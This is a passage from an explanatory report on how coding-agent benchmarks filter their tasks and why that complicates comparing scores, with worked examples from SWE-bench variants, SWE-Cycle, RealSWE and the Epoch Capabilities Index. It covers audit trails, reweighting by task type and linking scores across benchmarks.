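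Questions that the filters had wrongly kept were harder to find, because nothing distinguished them from the rest. The figure filter searched for phrases that point to a picture, such as "the figure below", so it missed a question that asks for the name of the muscle marked with an asterisk. The team noticed such cases only when it looked into subjects with low scores after the first release. It then reviewed all 148 subjects and withdrew another 2,180 questions, about 86% of them because they depended on a missing figure. If all 6,113 of the filter's original removals were correct, it had caught only about three quarters of the figure-dependent questions now known.

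The 2,180 questions are less than 1% of the published set, so they barely affected overall scores. But 277 of them were in dentistry and 142 in diagnostic radiology, where pictures matter most. Huang and colleagues published a list of the withdrawn questions and recalculated every score without them.

Tasks that pass a coding benchmark's filter may still have undetected defects, as may the unflagged tasks in OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro. Reviewers can estimate how many defective tasks a filter missed by rereading a random sample of the remaining tasks. If they reread 300 from a very large benchmark and find no defects, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are defective, assuming they recognise a defect when they see one. A random sample can still miss a cluster of defects in one small category, so it makes sense to sample each language or repository separately.

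### Ganhotra's case for an audit trail

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues from four premises for a single rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail".

The first premise is that people make decisions based on these scores. AI companies quote them when they launch models, and Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which benchmark scores were a routine part of choosing a model. An engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" might reorganise a team around the model. This premise is hard to dispute, though scores can be a routine part of the choice without deciding it.

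Ganhotra then claims that many scores don't deserve that trust, noting that OpenAI reversed its position on Verified after eighteen months and on SWE-Bench Pro after five. Ganhotra also cites a 2024 study of two older benchmarks, where models scored 32% to 62.5% worse on the problems least similar to their training data than on the most similar ones. OpenAI's audits are stronger evidence than this study, because the older benchmarks test short, self-contained programs, and problems that resemble a lot of existing code may simply be easier.

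Ganhotra then argues that outsiders can't correct the scores. OpenAI reported how many SWE-Bench Pro tasks were broken but did not publish a label for each task. Without them, the best model, which passed 587 tasks in all, could have scored anywhere from 70% to 100% on the 482 tasks that the engineers did not judge broken. Companies' internal benchmarks are even harder to check. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its "Expert-SWE (Internal)" benchmark but, according to Ganhotra, disclosed nothing about which tasks it contains or how they were vetted.

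*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Ghaderi, 2026) offers some independent evidence that benchmark papers leave out a lot. It scores papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they describe their test runs. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four on older, static benchmarks averaged 0.66. One person did all the scoring in a single pass, so the figures are rough. The scoring covers how the agents were run, so a paper could get full marks without mentioning any discarded tasks.

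The last premise is that better reporting is feasible, because researchers have already proposed most of the disclosures. An audit trail would state:

- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed
- which unstated details the tests require
- what the builders did about leaked answers
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score, if part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest

Ganhotra wants the same standard for companies' internal benchmarks.

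If the premises hold, they justify the rule as a condition for trusting a score. They don't show that a score with an audit trail is valid, since a trail can document a very narrow set of tasks. Most of the items also concern faults in the retained tasks, but a reader who wants to estimate a selection effect needs more detail about the removed tasks.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) recalculated results on five benchmarks without the tasks its auditor had flagged. Even removing only the tasks with major problems changed scores enough to matter for rankings, and the study recommends publishing scores both with and without the flagged tasks. The second score also needs care, because dropping flagged tasks is itself a filter and may leave an easier set, as the review behind SWE-bench Verified did.

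### Objections to publishing what builders removed

Publishing rejected tasks risks contamination, because other builders may want to repair the tasks later, and by then models may have been trained on the published fixes. The added risk is small for tasks from public repositories, since the pull requests are already on GitHub, although a tidy list makes them easier to collect. The risk is serious for unpublished tasks written by hand. Builders can reduce it by releasing the counts, reasons for rejection and task attributes while keeping the descriptions, tests and patches private. Readers would then have to trust that the attributes are accurate, unless the builders let an independent auditor see the tasks.

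Licences can prevent benchmark builders from redistributing code, but a table of repository names, patch sizes and reasons for removal contains none of that code. A fuller release is sometimes possible. Longtail-SWE, for example, puts its own material under open licences and leaves everything taken from other projects under its original terms.

Removals are harder to report for private code, because even a repository's name may be confidential. Lu and colleagues built one benchmark from public coding sessions and another, CropEnterprise, from a company's internal records. They describe the private one through overall statistics. They also asked the engineers who wrote the code to check a sample of the reconstructed tasks, and the engineers approved more than 94% of the task boundaries, descriptions and quality criteria. Companies can report removals as overall statistics too, using categories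 broad enough that no single project can be identified. Outsiders can't verify these numbers, but they can see whether the filters removed mostly large changes or mostly small ones.

Publishing the counts adds little cost because the filtering scripts already produce them. Checking the discarded tasks is more expensive. In Bouzenia and Pradel's study, Claude Opus 5 cost about $10 for each task it built, roughly forty times as much as the DeepSeek model, and human review costs far more. Checking a sample of 50 or 100 discarded tasks from each stage keeps the expense down.

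Builders may also fear that publishing a task count for each stage will make their benchmark look worse than its rivals, and they are partly right. The apparent surplus of tasks in ContextBench's pool came to light only because its builders published these counts, and a team that reports only a final number never faces such questions. This is a reason to expect the same record from every benchmark, as Ganhotra proposes, instead of leaving disclosure voluntary.

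### A specimen report

A useful record can fit on one page. The benchmark, agents and numbers below are invented.

Candidate pool: 4,000 tasks from merged pull requests in 60 public repositories, collected on 1 September 2026. The filters ran in the order shown.

| Reason for removal | Removed | Left | Median patch size of removed tasks | Check on a random sample of removed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
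| Same pull request as another task | 200 | 3,800 | 22 lines | All 50 were duplicates |
| Project did not install, or reference patch failed | 1,800 | 2,000 | 24 lines | A stronger model got 12 of 50 working |
| Two of three reviewers found a defect | 800 | 1,200 | 41 lines | New reviewers judged 9 of 50 sound |
| Agent B solved it in all five runs | 700 | 500 | 9 lines | Agent A passed 95 of 100 |

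- Retained set: 500 tasks from 38 repositories, with a median patch of 28 lines. New reviewers reread 150 of them and found 6 defective (4%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 8%).
- Agent A's score on the retained set: 60%, with a margin of error of about 4 points if the tasks are independent. Agent A took no part in selecting the tasks.
- Agent A's estimated score on the 1,200 tasks that passed review, including the easy ones: 80%. Sampling the easy tasks adds a margin of about 2.5 points.
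- Agent A's possible score on all 3,800 distinct tasks: 25% to 94%. Nobody ran it on the 2,600 tasks that failed installation or review.
- Released: the 500 tasks, plus the language, patch size and reason for removal of every rejected candidate. The builders are keeping the rejected descriptions, tests and patches private so that they can repair some of those tasks later.

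## Comparing scores from benchmarks that were filtered differently

A full record of removals shows which tasks a score covers. But most people use scores to make comparisons, such as choosing which agent to buy or relating results on one benchmark to those on another. The table lists five comparative claims, from best to least supported.

| Claim | What it assumes | How filtering can break it |
|---|---|---|
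| Agent A beats agent B on these tasks | Same tasks, same grading, and a lead too large for chance | One agent's failures helped choose the tasks |
| A also leads on a second benchmark | The second set doesn't favour B's strengths | The two filters keep different mixes of work |
| A is better at bug fixes than at new features | The two kinds of task are equally hard in other ways | The filter is stricter with one kind than the other |
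| Benchmark X is harder than benchmark Y | Agents score lower on X because of the work itself | X keeps more broken tasks, or tasks chosen because agents failed them |
| A score on X converts to a score on Y | A single ability determines both scores | Each filter moves different agents by different amounts |

### Two agents on the same tasks

Filtering does the least harm when both agents attempt the same tasks, because it removes the same tasks for both. The main remaining problem is chance, and *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of the SWE-bench leaderboards' order it could explain. The audit needed no new runs because the leaderboards publish a pass or fail for every task.

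On SWE-bench Verified, the team used McNemar's test to compare each of the top thirty submissions with the next one down and found no significant difference in any of the 29 pairs. Neighbours' totals typically differed by one task, but about 61 tasks were solved by only one of the two. With that many mismatches, a lead must reach about 17 tasks, or 3.4 percentage points, to be significant.

On the original test set of 2,294 tasks, 14 of the 23 pairs of neighbouring submissions did differ. The larger number of tasks helps, but so does the wider spread of scores. The 24 submissions range from 0.2% to 52.6%, while the top thirty on Verified lie within 8.8 points of each other. The review that cut SWE-bench to 500 tasks is therefore only part of the reason scores on Verified don't distinguish the leaders.

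Scores reported under the same benchmark name can also cover different tasks. Epoch AI notes that the published Verified scores for GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cover 477 and 489 tasks, respectively, while its own runs use 484. The effect is usually small. Leaving out the 16 tasks that Epoch excludes changes GPT-5 Mini's score by 0.1 points, and the largest possible change is 3.2 points.

Agent software matters far more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears on the Verified leaderboard with nine different sets of agent software, and Liu and colleagues found that it solved between 168 and 317 tasks depending on the set, a difference of 29.8 percentage points. Readers can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount for each piece of software, because some pairs change order when the model changes. A lead on identical tasks therefore usually shows that one complete agent did better than another, and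 only sometimes that its model is better.

### When a ranking carries over to a second benchmark

People usually defend differently filtered benchmarks by saying that they rank agents in much the same order, which is probably true when the agents clearly differ in strength. Liu and colleagues compared pairs among the 16 strongest submissions on Verified. In the median pair, the stronger agent solved 93.5% of the tasks that the weaker one solved, compared with the 77.4% expected if their successes were unrelated. A filter can put the weaker agent ahead only by favouring tasks that the weaker agent alone solves, and there are few of these when the overlap is so large. The tasks solved by the models in the 2023 experiments overlapped far less.

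Filtering can still change close rankings. The top two submissions on Verified each solve 396 tasks and have 378 in common, so each solves 18 that the other does not. A filter that happened to remove one more task from one set of 18 than from the other would break the tie for first place.

Evidence from separate benchmarks is consistent with this. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) compares the rankings of ten models on Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1. Most of the disagreement comes from Kimi K2, which falls from fourth to eighth, and Gemma 4 26B, which rises from ninth to sixth. Those two moves alone limit the rank correlation to at most 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement.

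Stronger models can also swap ranks between benchmarks. In *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a report on a new model, Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi K3 by 92.2% to 80.8% on Verified but trails it by 77.3% to 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The report's table uses the highest score reported for each model, whatever the set-up, so different agent software may explain some of the reversal. The two benchmarks also contain different kinds of work, so they differ in more than how their tasks were selected.

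Rewording task descriptions can change a benchmark's rankings even when the tasks stay the same. When Kim and colleagues replaced the original descriptions of RealSWE's 381 tasks with realistic requests, MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to second, passing Qwen3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The models in first, fifth, sixth and seventh place kept their positions, and the two rankings have a correlation of 0.89.

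How well rankings agree also depends on how much the agents differ in ability. Liu and colleagues calculated a standard measure of how consistently Verified's tasks rank the submissions, where 1 is perfect. This measure is 0.994 across all 134 submissions but 0.475 across the top ten. A high correlation across agents of mixed ability is therefore good evidence that strong agents will beat weak ones on other benchmarks, but poor evidence about which of five leading agents is best.

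Agreement about rank also doesn't establish how well the agents perform. Two benchmarks can put every agent in the same order while one gives scores 25 points lower. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), six models attempted tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's combined index of benchmarks, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

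### How SWE-Cycle selected its tasks

Scores from different benchmarks can also agree because the benchmarks share tasks. ContextBench, RealSWE and SWE-Cycle all take tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, but filter those tasks by different rules.

Guan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Cycle*, wanted to test more of a developer's job than the fix alone. Agents also have to set up the software environment and write tests, first as separate exercises and then all in one session. The builders took 1,531 tasks from three benchmarks and filtered them in three stages:

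| Tasks remaining after | Verified | Pro | Multilingual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | 500 | 731 | 300 | 1,531 |
| Contamination check | 499 | 607 | 297 | 1,403 |
| Complexity check | 239 | 209 | 75 | 523 |
| Test check | 225 | 203 | 61 | 489 |

In the contamination check, the model DeepSeek-V3.2 tried to write each patch without seeing the issue. If it succeeded, the builders assumed it had seen the task in training. The check removed 124 tasks from Pro and only one from Verified, although OpenAI's memorization probe had found fewer and milder cases on Pro. This may be because Pro supplies a list of requirements, and sometimes an interface, separately from the issue. If the builders withheld only the issue, the model could have worked from this other material. The check would then have removed tasks with detailed specifications rather than tasks the model remembered.

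The complexity check made the largest cut. It kept a task only if the original pull request had at least one review comment and the work took at least a day to resolve. Guan and colleagues wanted to exclude quick, trivial edits. But the rule selects partly by how a project runs its reviews, because a one-line fix can wait a week for a busy maintainer, and an experienced developer can merge a large change the same afternoon without discussion.

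Finally, the builders ran the tests with and without the reference patch and removed 34 tasks whose tests didn't give the expected results. Like other checks that rely on the reference patch, this one can't detect overly strict tests. The builders also cite OpenAI's figure of nearly 60% defective tasks as if it applied to all of Verified, but OpenAI audited only difficult tasks.

The chain raised Verified's share of the tasks from 33% to 46%. The next table gives the share of coding tasks that each model solved, by source. All six models used the same agent software. A task counts as solved only if a judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, gives full marks to both the code and the way it runs.

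| Model | Verified | Pro | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.3% | 28.1% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 29.1% | 31.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 48.0% | 30.5% | 29.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48.0% | 22.2% | 24.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 47.1% | 16.3% | 24.6% |
| Qwen-3.5 | 36.4% | 19.2% | 32.8% |

At these rates, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would score about 37.6% on the original mix of sources and 40.5% on the final one. The shift towards Verified would therefore raise its score by about 3 points, even if the filters left the difficulty within each source unchanged.

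The order of the models changes between columns. Claude, GPT-5.4 and GLM are the top three on Pro, in the reverse of their order on Verified, but only about five tasks separate them there. Qwen is last on Verified and second on Multilingual, but this larger change may be chance, because the Multilingual column covers 61 tasks and has a margin of error of about 11 points.

### What agreement between overlapping benchmarks would show

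| | ContextBench | SWE-Cycle | RealSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Verified, Pro and two others | Verified, Pro and Multilingual | Verified and Pro |
| Tasks kept | 1,136 of 4,497 | 489 of 1,531 | 381 of 1,229 |
| Main preference | Few agents solved it; large, scattered edits | Discussed in review, open for a day or more | Detailed description |

SWE-Cycle kept 428 of the 1,231 tasks in Verified and the public part of Pro, and RealSWE kept 381. If the two selections were unrelated, about 130 tasks would be in both. If an agent's RealSWE score was too high by chance, about a quarter of that excess would then carry over to its SWE-Cycle score, so the second score would not be fully independent evidence.

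The benchmarks also inherit defects from their sources. RealSWE and ContextBench grade agents with the source benchmarks' tests, including some that OpenAI's audits found faulty. An agent that is good at guessing unstated requirements would have an advantage on both. SWE-Cycle's judge also reads the code and the test logs, so it can overrule some faulty tests, but it uses the original patch as a reference.

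If all three benchmarks ranked agents the same way, that would be evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on whether tasks were selected for scattered edits, long reviews or detailed descriptions. The ranking could still be affected by faults in Verified and Pro, and it might not hold for projects outside them. Disagreement too large to be due to chance would be more informative, because it would suggest that the agents differ in how well they handle what one of the filters selects for.

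Nobody can currently tell whether the three agree, because no model appears in the main comparisons of more than one. A partial check is possible without running an agent, since the leaderboard already has results for 134 submissions on every Verified task. Anyone with the three lists of selected tasks could rank those submissions on the Verified part of each list.

### Why one agent scores lower on Pro than on Verified

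Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 53.3% of SWE-Cycle's Verified tasks and 28.1% of its Pro tasks. All six models did worse on Pro, so this set of Pro tasks is clearly harder for them to pass. Whether it contains harder programming is less clear, because several other differences could explain some of the 25 points:

- Task type. Verified consists mostly of bug fixes, and Pro has many more new features.
- Size. Verified includes many changes of one or two lines, which Pro's builders left out. SWE-Cycle's complexity check may have narrowed this gap.
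- Language. Verified is all Python. Of the 203 Pro tasks in SWE-Cycle, about 112 are in Python, judging by its overall language figures.
- Defects. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 35% of Pro's public tasks for overly strict tests and 23% of Verified's. If those rates held here and every flagged task were impossible, defects would lower a score of 53% to about 45%. That explains at most 8 points or so, since agents do pass some flagged tasks.
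- Contamination. Models seem to remember more of Verified, which would raise their scores there. SWE-Cycle's own check removed almost nothing from Verified, so it can't have corrected this.
- Agent set-up. SWE-Cycle used the same software, time limit and judge for both sources, so set-up is an unlikely explanation here. It is a serious one when the two scores come from different companies' reports.

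These explanations overlap. A new feature tends to need a larger patch, and a larger patch has more details that could fail a strict test, so it would be wrong to estimate each effect separately and add them up.

Which benchmark is harder also depends on what the agent has to do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 set up the environment correctly for 95.1% of the Multilingual tasks and 85.3% of the Verified ones, yet it solved far fewer of the Multilingual coding tasks. Guan and colleagues suggest that the Multilingual projects are smaller and have simpler dependencies, but use less familiar languages and tools. Difficulty depends on the agent, too. *Apodex 1.1* reports a lower score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 than on Verified for Claude Opus 5, but a higher one for Kimi K3.

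### Reweighting by task type

Standardisation, a method demographers use to compare death rates, also works for benchmarks. To compare a town of pensioners with a town of young families, demographers apply one set of death rates by age to both populations. This shows how much of the difference between the towns' death rates comes from age alone.

Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to sort the tasks by type. Bug fixes make up 86.4% of Verified and 56.5% of Pro. Feature requests make up 13.6% and 43.2%, and two Pro tasks are neither. In RealSWE, with the original descriptions, DeepSeek V4 Pro resolved 59.4% of bug fixes and 48.3% of feature requests. Applying those two rates to each benchmark's mix (without the two odd tasks) gives:

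Verified: 0.864 × 59.4% + 0.136 × 48.3% = 57.9%

Pro: 0.567 × 59.4% + 0.433 × 48.3% = 54.6%

The mix of task types alone would therefore lower the score by 3.3 points. The same calculation for the other six models in RealSWE gives drops of 2.7 to 4.9 points. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 is similar, task type explains only a small part of its 25-point gap.

Even the 3.3 points may be too high, because task type is correlated with source. Before selection, 82% of the feature requests came from Pro, compared with 49% of the bug fixes. If RealSWE's 381 tasks have the same proportions, and agents score 25 points lower on Pro tasks than on Verified tasks of the same type, then they would score 8 points lower on features than on bug fixes just because more features come from Pro. That would leave less than 3 of the observed 11 points for task type and reduce the effect of the mix from 3.3 points to under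 1. Separate rates for each combination of source and task type would show how much task type matters.

The answer also depends on which classifier sorted the tasks. Slinko and colleagues' classifier, which used 16 task types, labelled 39.1% of Pro's tasks as bug fixes and 54.7% as new features. With those two shares scaled to total 100%, DeepSeek's score on Pro's mix would be 52.9% and the gap 5.0 points. Kim and colleagues found that their classifier matched human labels 95% of the time, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a missing option is a bug or a feature that hasn't been added.

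Reweighting corrects only for the attribute used to calculate the weights. It treats a Pro bug fix as no harder than a Verified one, and it doesn't remove any effect of defects, remembered answers or agent software. It also can't estimate an agent's success on work that a filter has removed completely, such as one-line fixes, which Pro doesn't have.

The same problem weakens claims about what an agent is good at. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lower score on features doesn't show that it is particularly weak at them, because all seven models in RealSWE did worse on features, by 9 to 17 points, and the features needed much larger patches (a median of 118 lines, compared with 36 for bug fixes). Comparing agents on the same tasks is safer. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 16.6 points lower on features than on bug fixes, while Qwen3.7 Plus scored 9.2 points lower, which suggests that Haiku is relatively weaker on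 these features.

### Converting scores through shared agents

Converting a score from one benchmark to another requires some tasks that appear in both or some agents that have taken both. School examiners likewise use shared questions or shared students to compare exam papers from different years.

SWE-Cycle's table gives six models' scores on both Verified and Pro tasks, which can be used to predict another agent's Pro score from its Verified score. A simple method converts each percentage p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and assumes that moving to Pro lowers every agent's log-odds by the same amount. The drop averages 1.06 across the six models, so the method predicts 26% on Pro for an agent that scores 50% on Verified. Using only GLM-5.1's drop gives 32%, and using only MiniMax-M2.7's gives 18%. Chance accounts for some of that spread, since each Pro score has a margin of error of about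 6 points. Any spread beyond chance would mean that no single conversion fits every agent.

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests, makes this approach more rigorous. It estimates each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty together, using all the results. Liu and colleagues fitted such a model to individual Verified tasks and found that the benchmark provides 2.3 times as much information about a middling submission as about one in the top ten.

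### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known use of linking in AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which treats whole benchmarks as the items. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the original method. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks and estimates their relative difficulty using models tested on more than one of them. Two models can therefore receive comparable ECI values even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

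Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all three jointly, using Bayesian statistics, which also gives a 90% range for each model. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about a model's capability.

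Two benchmarks in Epoch's example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but different slopes:

| Expected score | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Model at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Model at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |

We can convert a score from one benchmark to another by running the formula backwards for the first and forwards for the second. This way, 60% on WeirdML corresponds to about 74% on ARC-AGI. But ARC-AGI's steeper slope magnifies errors. If the WeirdML score could be between 55% and 65%, the converted score could be between 63% and 84%, before counting any error in the slopes or difficulties.

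Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record index score of 174, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 169, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record within days. Small gaps between leaders deserve caution, because Epoch AI refits the whole index as results arrive, which can shift a model's score slightly even when its own data stay the same. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, and Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October 2026 listed it at 166.

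The method assumes, as Epoch AI puts it, that each model has "a single number representing its “capability”". Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* offers a way to examine that assumption by keeping the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimating each model's capability from its results in one field. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 on the general index by 166 to 164 but trails it in software engineering by 164 to 167. The gaps are only 2 and 3 points, so the reversal suggests but does not prove that one number is too few. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low values despite being very capable in their own field.

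Filtering matters to the index because the index gives each benchmark a single difficulty, D. If a filter makes a benchmark harder for every model by the same amount in log-odds, D rises and the models' relative positions don't change. But a filter based on failures by one company's models, or one that removes a kind of work that some models do well, affects different models by different amounts. D can't account for these differences, so the formula treats them as noise or counts them towards a model's capability. One such filter has little influence on the general index, which uses 41 benchmarks, but it can have much more influence on a software value, which can rest on as few as two.

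Linking benchmarks doesn't fix their flaws, either. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, making their models look more capable than they are. Developers may also report only their best results, so Epoch adds its own runs and independent leaderboards. The index is a reasonable summary of general strength, but it is weak evidence for a claim such as "this agent would score 40% on Pro".

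### What current benchmarks record about their tasks

A better comparison would use labels for each task to adjust for difficulty, language and type of work together. To check how often those labels exist, Berndt and colleagues collected the coding benchmarks from the reports on three leading models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon) in October 2026. They published the results in November.

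The reports on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini together include nine benchmarks, and SWE-bench Verified is not among them. Five appear in only one report: four in either the Claude or the GPT-6 Astra report, and one in the Gemini report. Only DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench appear in all three, so a reader has few shared benchmarks on which to compare the models.

Seven of the nine benchmarks had enough public data for the team to examine what they record about each task. Six list the repository, and four list the programming language. Categories of work are also common, but they differ between benchmarks. SWE-Bench Pro labels tasks by area of knowledge, such as databases or authentication, while SWE Atlas divides them into answering questions about code, writing tests and refactoring.

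Only two of the seven benchmarks record how difficult each task is. Terminal-Bench estimates how long an expert would need, and SWE-Bench Pro marks some tasks as hard. Nobody can match hours to a yes-or-no label without having people rate the tasks again. The study is preliminary. An outsider could work out a task's language or patch size where the data include the reference patch, but difficulty is harder to reconstruct.
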